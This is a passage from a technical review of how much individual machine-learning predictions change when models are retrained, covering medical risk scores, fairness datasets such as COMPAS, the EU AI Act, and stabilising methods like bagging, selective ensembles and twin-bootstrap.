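| | 500 patients | 40,830 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New predictions for an original risk of 0.2 | about 0 to 0.8 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Average difference from the original prediction | 0.023 | 0.0028 |
| Largest average difference for any patient | 0.14 | 0.027 |

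The range from 0 to 0.8 reflects the most extreme of 500 bootstrap models. For every patient, the average difference from the original prediction was at most 0.14, so most of the new predictions must have been much closer to it than those extremes. The check may understate the variation for new patients, because each person assessed is in about 63% of the bootstrap samples.

The *c-statistic*, the usual measure of performance, hardly reveals the instability of individual predictions. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. Of the models based on 500 patients, 95% had c-statistics between 0.77 and 0.82.

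Riley and Collins also define a *classification instability index*, the share of bootstrap models that put a person on the other side of a decision threshold from the original model. With 500 patients and a threshold of 0.1, Riley and colleagues found an index of about 15 to 20% for some patients whose risk the original model put at 0.2. For these patients, that corresponds to churn of about 26 to 32% between two new models.

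#### Larger samples and the statin threshold

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, had enough British patient records to draw real samples instead of bootstrap samples. They treated the records of about 1.9 million women as the population, drew 1,000 samples of each of several sizes, and trained a model on each sample to predict the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. They did the same for men, with slightly more stable results. A model trained on the whole population provided a reference risk for each patient.

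The table shows the width, in percentage points, of the range that contains the middle 90% of a woman's predicted risks. Each figure is the median for women with that reference risk.

| Women in each sample | Reference risk 4–5% | 9–10% | 14–15% | 19–20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,434 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 21.9 | 29.2 |
| 2,954 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

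The smallest sample size comes from a published formula for limiting overfitting, and the next smallest comes from a common rule that requires ten cases of disease for each predictor. Neither was designed to make individuals' predicted risks stable.

The width falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a third. It shrinks much faster than Prastalo and Jablonka found for their chemistry networks, probably because each model here has only 13 coefficients to estimate.

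British guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, when the ten-year risk exceeds 10%. With the smallest training samples, 27% of models put patients with a reference risk of 14 to 15% below that threshold. That share fell to 16% when the ten-cases rule set the sample size, 2.5% with 10,000 patients and 0.01% with 50,000.

Choosing a model with good overall performance helped only a little. With 10,000 women per sample, keeping the third of models with the highest c-statistics narrowed the ranges by 18 to 19%.

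Predictions can also be less stable for groups with less data. Pate and colleagues report that one set of American risk equations used data from 9,098 white women and 11,240 white men, but only 2,641 African-American women and 1,647 African-American men. If the 1/√n pattern held and everything else were equal, the ranges would be about 1.9 times as wide for African-American women as for white women, and 2.6 times as wide for African-American men as for white men. The real ratios would also depend on how common the disease was in each group and how well the measurements predicted it.

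#### Neural networks for health care

Miller and Blume (2026) propose two measures in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. The *empirical prediction interval width* is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a person's predicted risks across retrainings. The *empirical decision flip rate* is the share of pairs of retrained models whose predictions for the person fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, which is that person's churn.

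They retrained each model 100 times on simulated data. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the average interval widths were:

| Model and what varied | 500 training examples | 5,000 training examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, new samples | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Network with two hidden layers, new samples | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| The same network, new seeds on one sample | 0.14 | 0.09 |

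The logistic regression and the network were both about 73% accurate with 500 examples, but the network's intervals were almost twice as wide.

Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect as comparable to that of resampling. That is reasonable for 5,000 examples but not for 500, where the seed produced only 28% of the width. If the predictions have similarly shaped distributions, the seed's share of the variance is about 8% at 500 examples and 36% at 5,000. This increase fits the pattern Atanasov and colleagues found, in which the seed matters more relative to the sample as the amount of data grows.

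Miller and Blume argue that developers should prefer the more stable model when accuracy is similar. Their simulation favours logistic regression because a logistic model generated the data, but the network was also less stable on the heart-attack data. There, the network's intervals were widest for high-risk patients, but most of those patients were far above the decision threshold of about 7%, so their classification rarely changed. For a treatment decision, the position of the interval relative to the threshold can matter more than its width.

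### Predictions about crime, credit and income

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures how often retrained models agree about a person, using data sets common in fairness research. It defines *self-consistency* as the probability that two models trained on different samples give the person the same label, which is 1 minus churn.

They usually trained 101 models on bootstrap samples for each of ten splits between training and test data. The data sets included COMPAS (whether defendants in the United States reoffend), Old Adult (income), two on credit from Germany and Taiwan, and three newer tasks based on Californian census data. They added about 244,000 mortgage applications from New York and about 577,000 from Texas. The models were logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests (averages of many varied trees), support vector machines and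 small neural networks.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that fewer than about 82% of the models gave the more common answer. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency of about 0.5, which means that the models were split roughly evenly between the two answers (a 60–40 split gives 0.52). On Old Adult, by contrast, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, though predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

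#### An ensemble that can decline to answer

Cooper and colleagues extend bagging by letting the combined model abstain. It gives the majority answer for a person if the self-consistency of the predictions for that person is at least 0.75, which requires a majority of about 85%, and otherwise abstains. The "simple" version combines ordinary models, while the "super" version combines models that are themselves bagged. The super version abstains less often because bagging has already made the individual models more consistent.

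Individual random forests had an average error of 17% on Old Adult. The simple version declines to answer for some people. Its average error was 8% for the people who received an answer and would have been close to 40% for those who did not. Declining therefore avoided many mistakes, but someone else still has to decide those cases. On COMPAS, the simple version would decline to answer for almost half of the people.

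Cooper and colleagues also compared error rates between groups. In each cell below, the first percentage is for the first group named in that row:

| Data, model and type of error | Average for individual models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old Adult, random forest: false negatives, men and women | 11.6% and 5.3% | 7.6% and 3.5% | 10.7% and 4.9% |
| New York mortgages, random forest: false negatives, Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants | 10.1% and 9.4% | 3.3% and 2.2% | 8.0% and 5.8% |
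| COMPAS, logistic regression: false positives, non-white and white defendants | 14.7% and 12.6% | 11.4% and 8.4% | 12.9% and 11.1% |

They conclude that most of these data sets are close to fair by standard measures once one accounts for arbitrariness. Old Adult is one of two exceptions.

The abstaining ensemble accounts for only part of the small gaps in error rates between groups. On the mortgage and COMPAS data, the gaps were already small for individual models, averaging 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points. The simple ensemble reduced errors for both groups but widened the gaps slightly, to 1.1 and 3.0 points. Earlier research seems to have found large gaps because it studied only a few models, and each group's error rate varied widely from model to model.

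The gap in error rates between groups can vary from model to model, which is a serious problem for research that measures unfairness from a handful of models. A small average gap offers limited reassurance to the people affected, because an organisation that deploys one model subjects them to that model's gap. The error rates of an ensemble that can decline to answer also leave out everyone for whom it declined. If past discrimination affected the recorded outcomes, equal error rates do not show that the predictions are fair.

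### Other good models for the same data

The studies above mostly measure variation across training samples. Predictive multiplicity, by contrast, can exist when the data never change.

*Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) distinguishes research on predictive multiplicity, which compares models that perform similarly, however they were found, from research on sampling variance, which compares models produced by the same procedure, whether or not they perform similarly.

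When Miller and Blume retrained a logistic regression on the same data with a deterministic method, its predictions did not change, but when they retrained it on new samples of 500 people, the interval was 0.26 wide. For any one data set, training always selected the same model from the many that would have fitted about equally well. George and colleagues point out that such a deterministic procedure can hide arbitrariness without resolving it, because the data it starts from still depend partly on chance.

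George and colleagues study the role of chance in the training labels. A borrower may have had a 70% chance of repaying a loan, but the data show only whether the borrower repaid. They define *regret* as the variance of a prediction when the people in the training data stay the same but their outcomes are drawn again from the same probabilities. To estimate it, they train a model, use its predicted probabilities to generate new labels, and retrain on those labels. The estimate depends on the first model being roughly right. If that model wrongly predicts every outcome with certainty, the generated labels never change and the estimated regret is zero.

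#### Medical images with the training data fixed

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) looked for multiplicity in medical image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of each of four types of network on each of five image collections. The 50 copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

The share of test images on which at least one copy disagreed with another ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. A single dissenting copy is enough for an image to count, so this share can be high even when the individual predictions are far from coin flips. If each copy had a 2% chance of giving an unusual answer to an image, at least one of 50 copies would do so 64% of the time, but two randomly chosen copies would disagree only 4% of the time.

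The description "equally valid" is also generous, because Lockfisch and colleagues treat two models as indistinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals for their error rates overlap. The ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so for one type of network this criterion could not distinguish an error rate of 7.1% from one just below 17.9%. They also used a more sensitive test, which compares the models' answers on the same images. For one network on abdominal scans, the overlap criterion distinguished only two copies from the best one, but the more sensitive test left only 12% of the other copies indistinguishable from the best on the test images.

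These objections affect how large the problem is more than whether it exists, since some patients' predictions did depend on a random choice that had no medical meaning. But the experiment kept the training images fixed, so it did not measure how much a different sample of patients would have changed the results.

### Are unstable decisions unfair?

The argument that they are unfair has three steps:

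1. For some people, the outcome depends on which sample happened to train the model.
2. Nothing about those people justifies the difference.
3. If nothing about a person justifies a difference in an important decision, the decision is arbitrary and therefore unfair.

Black and Fredrikson's leave-one-out unfairness applies the same idea to whether one other person is in the training data.

The evidence supports the first step well, but only for some people. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, 100 logistic regressions trained on COMPAS all made the same prediction for one person but split evenly between the two possible predictions for another, so only the second person can complain that the sample determined the outcome.

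#### Every estimate has some error

No finite sample can give perfectly precise risk estimates. Riley and colleagues accept that some instability is inevitable, and note that a model can still improve health in the population when its individual predictions are unstable. Doctors' judgements also depend partly on which patients they have happened to see.

This is a good defence against the charge that any instability is unfair, but a weaker one when a developer could have reduced or disclosed the instability. The ranges narrowed by about two-thirds when Pate and colleagues used 100,000 patients instead of 10,000. A developer who had those records but used only a tenth of them could not reasonably call the extra variation inevitable.

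The harm also depends on how far a person's true risk is from the threshold. Suppose a treatment's benefits and harms are equal at a risk of 10%. A patient whose true risk is 10% loses little from either decision, even if half of all models would give an estimate above the threshold. A patient whose true risk is 14% loses more if an unlucky training sample leads to an estimate below 10%.

This makes many unstable medical decisions less troubling, but the same reasoning does not apply to loans or detention. A loan applicant at the threshold still cares about the outcome, even if the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting the application.

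#### A fixed rule treats like cases alike

A second reply is that a trained model applies the same rule to everyone, so two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same result. Nobody chose the sample to harm either of them. The decision also depends on facts about the person, such as income or previous convictions.

These points exclude favouritism, but they do not justify the rule itself. Suppose an official tossed a coin once for each combination of characteristics and wrote the results in a table. The table would treat like cases alike, but a rejected applicant could still fairly ask why they were rejected. A trained model is much better than this table on average. But when retrained models split evenly on a person, the data give little more reason for one answer than for the other.

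Using one model everywhere can worsen the effects of an unusual training sample. If every employer uses the same model, an applicant rejected because of that sample is rejected everywhere, when a different model might have accepted them. Lockfisch and colleagues also note that multiplicity can sometimes help prevent such systematic exclusion.

The third step of the argument also needs more support. According to Lockfisch and colleagues, the philosophers Creel and Hellman hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, but can be wrong if the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary decision. For example, drawing lots between two equally qualified applicants is arbitrary, but many people would consider it fair. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients do have relevant rights, including informed consent and consistent treatment based on evidence. It is easy to make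 a similar case for detention, where people can normally expect reasons, but harder for an advertisement.

Even where a lottery would be fair, an unstable model is a poor substitute for one. A lottery gives people with equal claims an equal and known chance. With retrained models, one borderline applicant might get a favourable prediction 70% of the time and another 40%, and neither would know their chances.

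#### Averaging can hide a close decision

If an organisation averages the yes-or-no predictions of many models, the combined answer should depend less on the training sample. But someone who gets a "yes" from 51 of 101 models receives the same final "yes" as someone who gets it from all 101, unless the organisation also reports the split.

Averaging may also leave much of the instability in place. A random forest already averages many trees, yet nearly a quarter of the people in COMPAS received close to coin-flip predictions from retrained forests. Riley and colleagues point out more generally that the amount of data limits all methods, unless they can draw on reliable outside information.

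Even a perfectly stable prediction can leave a person's future behavior uncertain. If half of the people with certain characteristics reoffend, unlimited data would give a stable risk of 50%, and no model using only those characteristics could predict which of them will reoffend. Averaging the predictions of models trained on different samples can therefore address the complaint that the sample determined a decision, but not the complaint that the evidence was too weak to justify it. Reporting the uncertainty or withholding the prediction addresses the second complaint, though the person or procedure that then makes the decision may also be inconsistent.

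### A proposal under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that organisations report this uncertainty for each person. The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and medicine. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that companies that provide these systems should give users a tool that calculates a conflict ratio (the share of models giving the less common answer) for each person assessed. An employer could then have a person review an application on which the models were divided.

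Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude from three articles of the EU AI Act that providers must report performance for individuals, and that conflict ratios are one way to do so. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which they interpret broadly as how well the system achieves its purpose. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, and Article 13 requires information for the organisations that use the system. Both Annex IV and Article 13 refer to performance for "specific persons".

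The Act's wording gives this conclusion only limited support. Frohnapfel and colleagues end both quotations at "specific persons", but both passages continue "or groups of persons". A provider could therefore argue that reporting accuracy separately by age, sex or type of disease is enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues could answer that "specific persons" must add something to "groups of persons". But Article 13 requires this information only "when appropriate", and neither passage mentions disagreement between models.

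Frohnapfel and colleagues also acknowledge the practical difficulty that a provider writes the documentation before it knows whom the system will assess. They therefore want users to have a tool for calculating conflict ratios. They accept that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of users, so the suggestion is better understood as a way to serve the Act's aims.

A conflict ratio would also need careful explanation, because it does not show mistakes that all the models share and it depends on which models count as comparable. Frohnapfel and colleagues' best model in the employment experiment was 77.6% accurate, and they included any model within ten percentage points of it. Some of the conflict could therefore come from models that were clearly worse than the best one.

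Frohnapfel and colleagues expected most of the high-risk requirements to apply from August 2026, but noted that a proposed amendment might change this. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

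## Averaging models trained on resampled data

The average of several models usually depends less on chance than any one of them, because their random errors partly cancel. How much averaging reduces the effect of the training sample depends on how the models differ. In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed averaging models trained on different bootstrap samples, which he named *bagging* (short for "bootstrap aggregating").

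### How bagging works

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, describe bagging as a procedure that converts any learner into a new one:

1. Draw a random "bag" of examples from the training sample. In Breiman's version this is a bootstrap sample.
2. Train a model on the bag, with its own seed.
3. Repeat both steps until there are K models.
4. For each new input, average the K predictions.

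A variant, *subbagging*, draws each bag without replacement. Its bags are smaller than the sample, often half the size.

Bagging suits learners whose output jumps when the data change slightly. For example, a learner might output 1 if the average of its sample is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. If the population average is exactly at the cut-off, the learner outputs 0 and 1 equally often over fresh samples, so its variance is 0.25.

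With many bags, the bagged version outputs the share of bootstrap averages above the cut-off. This share rises gradually with the sample's average, from 16% when the average is one standard error below the cut-off to 50% at the cut-off and 84% one standard error above it. For large samples, the share is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance across fresh samples is 1/12, two-thirds less than without bagging.

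Turning the output into a label restores the jump, because the share is above one half almost exactly when the sample's average is above the cut-off. Labels from two fresh samples therefore still disagree half the time.

### What a deep ensemble leaves

A deep ensemble gives every network the same sample and changes only the seed. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to measure uncertainty and recommended five networks. For K networks, the variance of the average is

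sampling variance + (seed variance)/K

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) derives this formula by assuming that the sample and the seed contribute independent, normally distributed errors. The formula also follows from the law of total variance without that assumption, as long as the interaction between sample and seed counts as seed variance.

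Suppose the sampling variance is 0.03 and the seed variance is 0.01. Averaging five networks that differ only in their seeds reduces the total variance from 0.04 to 0.032, or by 20%. If the two values are swapped, the total falls to 0.016, or by 60%. Averaging more networks could remove at most 25% of the variance in the first case and 75% in the second.

Both situations seem to occur in practice. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, about 4 points of the 34.8% churn came from the sample alone, and nearly all the rest came from the interaction between the sample and the seed. By the formula, the squared disagreement between vote shares would be about 70% lower for two five-network ensembles than for two single networks. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training examples, the seed accounted for only about 8% of the variance, so averaging five networks would remove about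 6% of it.

The spread of predictions within a deep ensemble reflects only the seed variance. To estimate the variance due to the training sample, Sluijterman and colleagues save each network late in training and repeat the last stage with new labels, which they simulate from the network's own predictions. This gives a better estimate of the uncertainty but does not change the ensemble's predictions.

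### Averaging on the chemistry data

Prastalo and Jablonka compared bagging and deep ensembles on their nine chemistry data sets. They also tested two methods that train only one network. *Dropout averaging* averages 20 predictions, each made with a different random 20% of the hidden units switched off. *Weight averaging* averages the network's weights from the end of each pass in the second half of training.

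The table gives the churn between retrainings, in per cent:

| Data set | Single network | Dropout averaging | Weight averaging | Deep ensemble, K = 5 | Bagging, K = 2 | Bagging, K = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DILI | 16.8 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| CYP2D6-Sub | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Pgp | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| BACE | 16.1 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
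| TADF | 12.7 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| BBB-Martins | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| BBBP | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| AMES | 15.2 | 17.0 | 15.1 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.0 |

Bagging with five networks cut churn by 40 to 54%, while the other three methods had no consistent effect. Prastalo and Jablonka describe their main results as averages over three train-test splits, but the numbers match a single split in their appendix. The pattern is the same on the other two splits, where five-network bagging cut churn by 35 to 62%.

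MOF-thermal is an exception. Deep ensembles reduced its churn by 4.6 points (about a fifth) on one split and by 4.1 and 3.9 points on the other two. Weight averaging also reduced churn on all three, by 3.0 to 4.9 points.

Deep ensembles also reduced disagreement in the predicted probabilities more than in the labels. They lowered symmetric KL on all nine data sets, by 45% on MOF-thermal and by 5 to 23% on the others. If symmetric KL behaves roughly like variance, the formula for deep ensembles implies that the seed accounts for over half of the variance on MOF-thermal and 6 to 29% on the other data sets. Five-network bagging lowered symmetric KL by 83 to 89%.

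Bagging had a less consistent effect on shortlists. On BACE, the overlap between two retrained models' ten most promising molecules rose from 0.24 with single networks to 0.49 with bagging. On Pgp, it barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.23.

### Why the comparison favours bagging

The methods used different amounts of the training pool. For each retraining, a single network was trained on one bootstrap sample of the pool. In a deep ensemble, all five networks were trained on the same bootstrap sample, which contained about 63% of the pool's distinct molecules. In a bagged model, each of the five networks was trained on its own bootstrap sample from the whole pool, and together these samples contained about 99% of its distinct molecules.

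Any two bagged models therefore learned from almost the same molecules. As K grows, the predictions of both approach the average over all possible bootstrap samples of that pool, so churn between them tends to zero, except where two classes tie exactly. This would happen with any learner, even if training on a fresh sample from the population would change many predictions. The appendices repeat the experiment on other splits, but always compare models trained on samples from the same pool.

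The sample mean shows how misleading this can be. Suppose we want to estimate a population average from N measurements, each with variance σ². The table gives the variance of several estimates in units of σ²/N, for large N:

| Estimate | Variance within one fixed pool | Variance across fresh pools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the whole pool | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of one bootstrap sample | 1 | 2 |
| Average of five bootstrap means | 0.2 | 1.2 |
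| Average of unlimited bootstrap means | 0 | 1 |

For a fixed pool, averaging five bootstrap means cuts the variance to a fifth of that of a single bootstrap mean. When the pool is also redrawn each time, the variance of the five-bag average is 20% higher than that of the ordinary mean, because five bags do not fully average away the noise from resampling. With unlimited bags, the bagged estimate equals the ordinary mean. The textbook *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains more generally that adding bootstrap samples brings the average closer to what the training set's own distribution implies, which is not the same as what the population implies.

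The chemistry results are close to what averaging independent draws would produce with any learner. The average of K independent draws has a standard deviation 1/√K times that of a single draw, so the typical gap between two averaged numerical predictions should fall by 29% with two networks and 55% with five. Prastalo and Jablonka found falls of 29 to 32% and 55 to 58% on their three data sets with continuous quantities.

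Deep ensembles would have had a similar advantage if each had trained on the whole pool. Retrained ensembles would then have differed only in their seeds, so churn between them would also have tended to zero as K grew. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, on eight of the nine data sets, averaging over seeds on one bootstrap sample removes little of the difference between models trained on different bootstrap samples.

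### What bagging can do across fresh samples

Bagging can still help with fresh samples, as it does for the learner with a cut-off. A short argument gives an upper bound on the variance of any subbagged learner whose bags each contain half the sample. Let v be the variance of one model trained on half a fresh sample.

1. Split the sample at random into two halves and train a model on each. The halves have no examples in common, so the two models are independent and their average has variance v/2.
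2. Average this result over all possible splits. Averaging quantities that each have variance v/2 cannot produce a higher variance.
3. The result is the subbagged model with unlimited bags, so its variance is at most v/2.

Any benefit of averaging models trained on resampled data, compared with training one model on the full sample, depends on how quickly variance falls with more data. If variance is proportional to 1/n, as it is for the sample mean, a model trained on half the sample has twice the variance, and averaging is not guaranteed to improve on the full-sample model.

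The gain is larger for learners that improve slowly with more data. On BACE, symmetric KL fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.2), so halving the data would raise disagreement by only 15%. If squared disagreement followed the same law, subbagging with unlimited bags would cut it by at least 43% relative to a network trained on the full sample. With only five bags, each a random half of the sample, the cut would be at least 31%. These estimates are rough because the exponent comes from bootstrap samples of a single pool in one data set.

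A direct test could use existing measurements. The 4,658 training molecules in AMES could be split into two separate pools of over 2,300 each. One could train a single network, a deep ensemble and a bagged model on each whole pool, then compare the two versions of each method on the same test molecules. Until someone does this, the 40 to 54% reduction is best read as a result about resampling one pool. Cooper and colleagues found unstable random forests, which is a reason for caution.

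### Lost examples and lower accuracy

Each model in a bagged ensemble trains on fewer distinct examples, which can make it less accurate. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagged ensembles of image networks were less accurate than ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting weights. In a control experiment, networks trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the training set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the missing examples were the main cause.

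Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that bagging made their ensembles worse. They recommend training every network on the full data set, because random starting weights and the random order of training examples already make the networks differ. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports worse performance with bagging in all its experiments.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) cites an even less favourable result by Nixon and colleagues, in which ensembles of networks trained on random subsets did no better than one network trained on all the data. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues object that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on tasks with little noise, and scored each prediction separately. In their own experiments, resampling improved uncertainty estimates when some inputs had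 much noisier labels than others. This is a good reason to resample when estimating a model's uncertainty, but they did not measure whether resampling makes predictions more stable.

These findings seem to conflict with Prastalo and Jablonka's claim that bagging does not reduce accuracy. Their baseline, however, was a network trained on one bootstrap sample, whereas a laboratory would normally train on its whole pool. The same problem affects their test on BACE of a network that reads a molecule's atoms and bonds as a graph. Bagging five networks raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.6%, but some of that gain may only make up for the molecules that a single bootstrap sample leaves out.

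### How much one example can matter

Soloff and colleagues prove a guarantee for bagging that makes no assumptions about the data or the learner, except that predictions lie in a fixed range. They call a learner *(ε, δ)-stable* if, for every training set and every input, removing an example changes the prediction by more than ε for at most a share δ of the examples. With n examples, a share p of them in each bag and enough bags, subbagging satisfies this whenever δε² is at least on the order of

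(1/n) · p/(1 − p)

If δ stays the same, the guaranteed ε therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The reason is easiest to see when predictions lie between 0 and 1 and each example enters each bag independently with probability p. With unlimited bags, removing example i leaves the average over the bags that did not contain it. The change, Δᵢ, is large only if bags with the example give clearly different predictions from bags without it. But the variance of predictions between bags is at most 0.25, and each influential example has to account for a separate part of it. Working this through gives

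Σ Δᵢ² ≤ p/(4(1 − p))

With p = ½, the right-hand side is 0.25. At most 100 examples can each change a given prediction by more than 0.05, since 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. This limit is the same whether the sample has 1,000 examples or a million, so the largest possible share of such influential examples shrinks as the sample grows. They could still include the only example of a rare type.

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to changes of several examples. Extending it to replacement of the whole sample is much harder. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the sum above limits the variance across fresh samples to 0.25 when p = ½, but this is already the maximum variance for any prediction between 0 and 1. Bags containing a tenth of the sample would lower the limit to 0.028 but would reduce accuracy more.

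### Returning more than one label

Even when predicted probabilities are stable, the predicted label can be unstable if they are close to the boundary between classes. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) therefore replaces the usual rule of picking the most probable class with the *inflated argmax*, which can return several classes. It includes a class if a small change in the probabilities would make that class the most probable by a set margin.

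With two classes, the rule returns both when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, where ε controls how cautious the rule is. For ε = 0.05, this happens when the probability of "yes" is between about 0.482 and 0.518. With any number of classes, if two lists of class probabilities are less than ε apart in Euclidean distance, the sets of labels the rule returns for them share at least one label. Soloff and colleagues also prove that, among rules that have this property, treat all classes alike and always include the most probable class, none returns a single label more often than this one.

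For a subbagged classifier with L classes, the share of single-example removals that produce two sets with no label in common is at most

(1 − 1/L)/((n − 1)ε²) · p/(1 − p)

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten classes. They trained small networks on 1,000 bags, each with half of the 60,000 training images, and repeated this after removing each of 500 images in turn. With ε = 0.05, at most 0.6% of removals can produce conflicting sets, according to the formula.

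| Method | Exactly one label, and correct | Average number of labels | Conflicts for the worst test image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network, usual rule | 87.9% | 1 | 100% of removals |
| Single network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Subbagging, usual rule | 89.3% | 1 | 96.6% |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Neither averaging nor the new rule was enough alone, but together they eliminated conflicts on all 10,000 test images with a small loss of accuracy. The standard for avoiding a conflict is modest, however. The sets {shirt, coat} and {coat, dress} count as compatible because both contain "coat", and in a two-class task, returning both classes amounts to declining to answer.

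For two fresh samples, ε would have to be much larger. If the probability of "yes" typically differed by up to 0.2 between samples, the method would have to return both labels for every prediction between 0.4 and 0.6 to guarantee a common label.

### Answering only after a clear vote

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use votes instead of probabilities. A *selective ensemble* works as follows:

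1. Train several models independently, and let each vote for a class.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular classes.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both classes were equally popular among all possible retrained models.
4. Give the winning class if this probability is at most a chosen level α, and abstain otherwise.

With α = 0.05 and two classes, ten models must split at least nine to one to avoid abstaining, because the calculated probability is 2.1% for that split and 10.9% for eight to two. An ensemble of five models would always abstain, since even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25%.

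Black and colleagues prove that the ensemble contradicts the most common answer among all possible retrained models with probability at most α. If it abstains on a share β of inputs, two such ensembles give different outputs on at most a share 2(α + β) of inputs. This bound is 20% when α and β are both 0.05, but it includes cases where one ensemble answers and the other abstains. Opposite answers are far rarer. With ten models per ensemble and two classes, they are most likely on an input where retrained models split evenly, and even there they occur in only about one in 4,300 trials.

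Black and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks on seven data sets, changing either the seeds or one training example. The ensembles never gave conflicting answers, and they abstained on 1 to 5% of inputs in most cases. Ensembles also gave more consistent explanations. On a German credit data set, single networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most influential features. Across the data sets, simple averaging doubled the agreement between explanations on the main measures.

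The guarantee covers only the sources of randomness that vary between the models. Suppose 95% of networks trained on sample A output "yes" for an input, but only 5% of those trained on sample B do. An ensemble of ten networks that differ only in their seed would return the usual answer for its own sample 91% of the time. Two such ensembles, one for each sample, would therefore both pass the test and give opposite answers about 84% of the time. Bootstrap samples from one pool have a similar weakness, because all the models depend on that pool.

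The guarantee does extend to fresh samples if each network is trained on its own sample. A developer could divide a large data set into ten separate parts and train a network on each. If another developer did the same with different data from the same population, the two ensembles would rarely give opposite answers. But each network would be trained on only a tenth of the data, so the networks would probably be less accurate and the ensembles would abstain more often.

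## Training procedures that make predictions depend less on the sample

Unlike averaging, the procedures in this section change how each network is trained, so that networks trained on different samples make more similar predictions.

Reducing churn means little if accuracy also falls, because a model that always gives the same answer has no churn. In the BBB-Martins data, 78% of the test molecules enter the brain, so a model that answered "enters" every time would have zero churn and 78% accuracy. The ordinary network has 8.0% churn and 86.7% accuracy.

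### Twin-bootstrap

Prastalo and Jablonka propose a method called *twin-bootstrap*, which trains two networks together:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples from the training pool, one for each network.
2. At each training step, take a batch of examples from each sample and run both networks on both batches.
3. Compute each network's cross-entropy loss on its own batch.
4. Compute the symmetric KL between the two networks' predictions on both batches, and multiply it by a weight λ. This is the consistency penalty.
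5. Adjust both networks to reduce the sum of the two losses and the penalty.
6. After training, average the two networks' predictions.

With λ = 0, this is bagging with two networks. The training time is about the same for any λ.

The penalty would achieve nothing if each model were just a sample average. Suppose that the two samples have averages x and y, and we choose numbers a and b to minimise

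(a − x)² + (b − y)² + λ(a − b)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero and adding the two equations gives a + b = x + y. A larger λ brings a and b closer together but does not change their average. Any gain over bagging must therefore come from the way networks differ from averages. For example, a network can change its function to fit a single odd label, and the penalty increases the loss if the other network does not change in the same way.

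The gain on the chemistry data was large but uneven:

| Data set | Churn with twin-bootstrap | Compared with bagging, K = 2 | Compared with bagging, K = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DILI | 14.1% | +10% | +68% |
| CYP2D6-Sub | 4.0% | −45% | −34% |
| Pgp | 6.7% | −15% | +14% |
| BACE | 5.7% | −57% | −41% |
| TADF | 8.0% | −17% | +19% |
| MOF-thermal | 7.7% | −52% | −32% |
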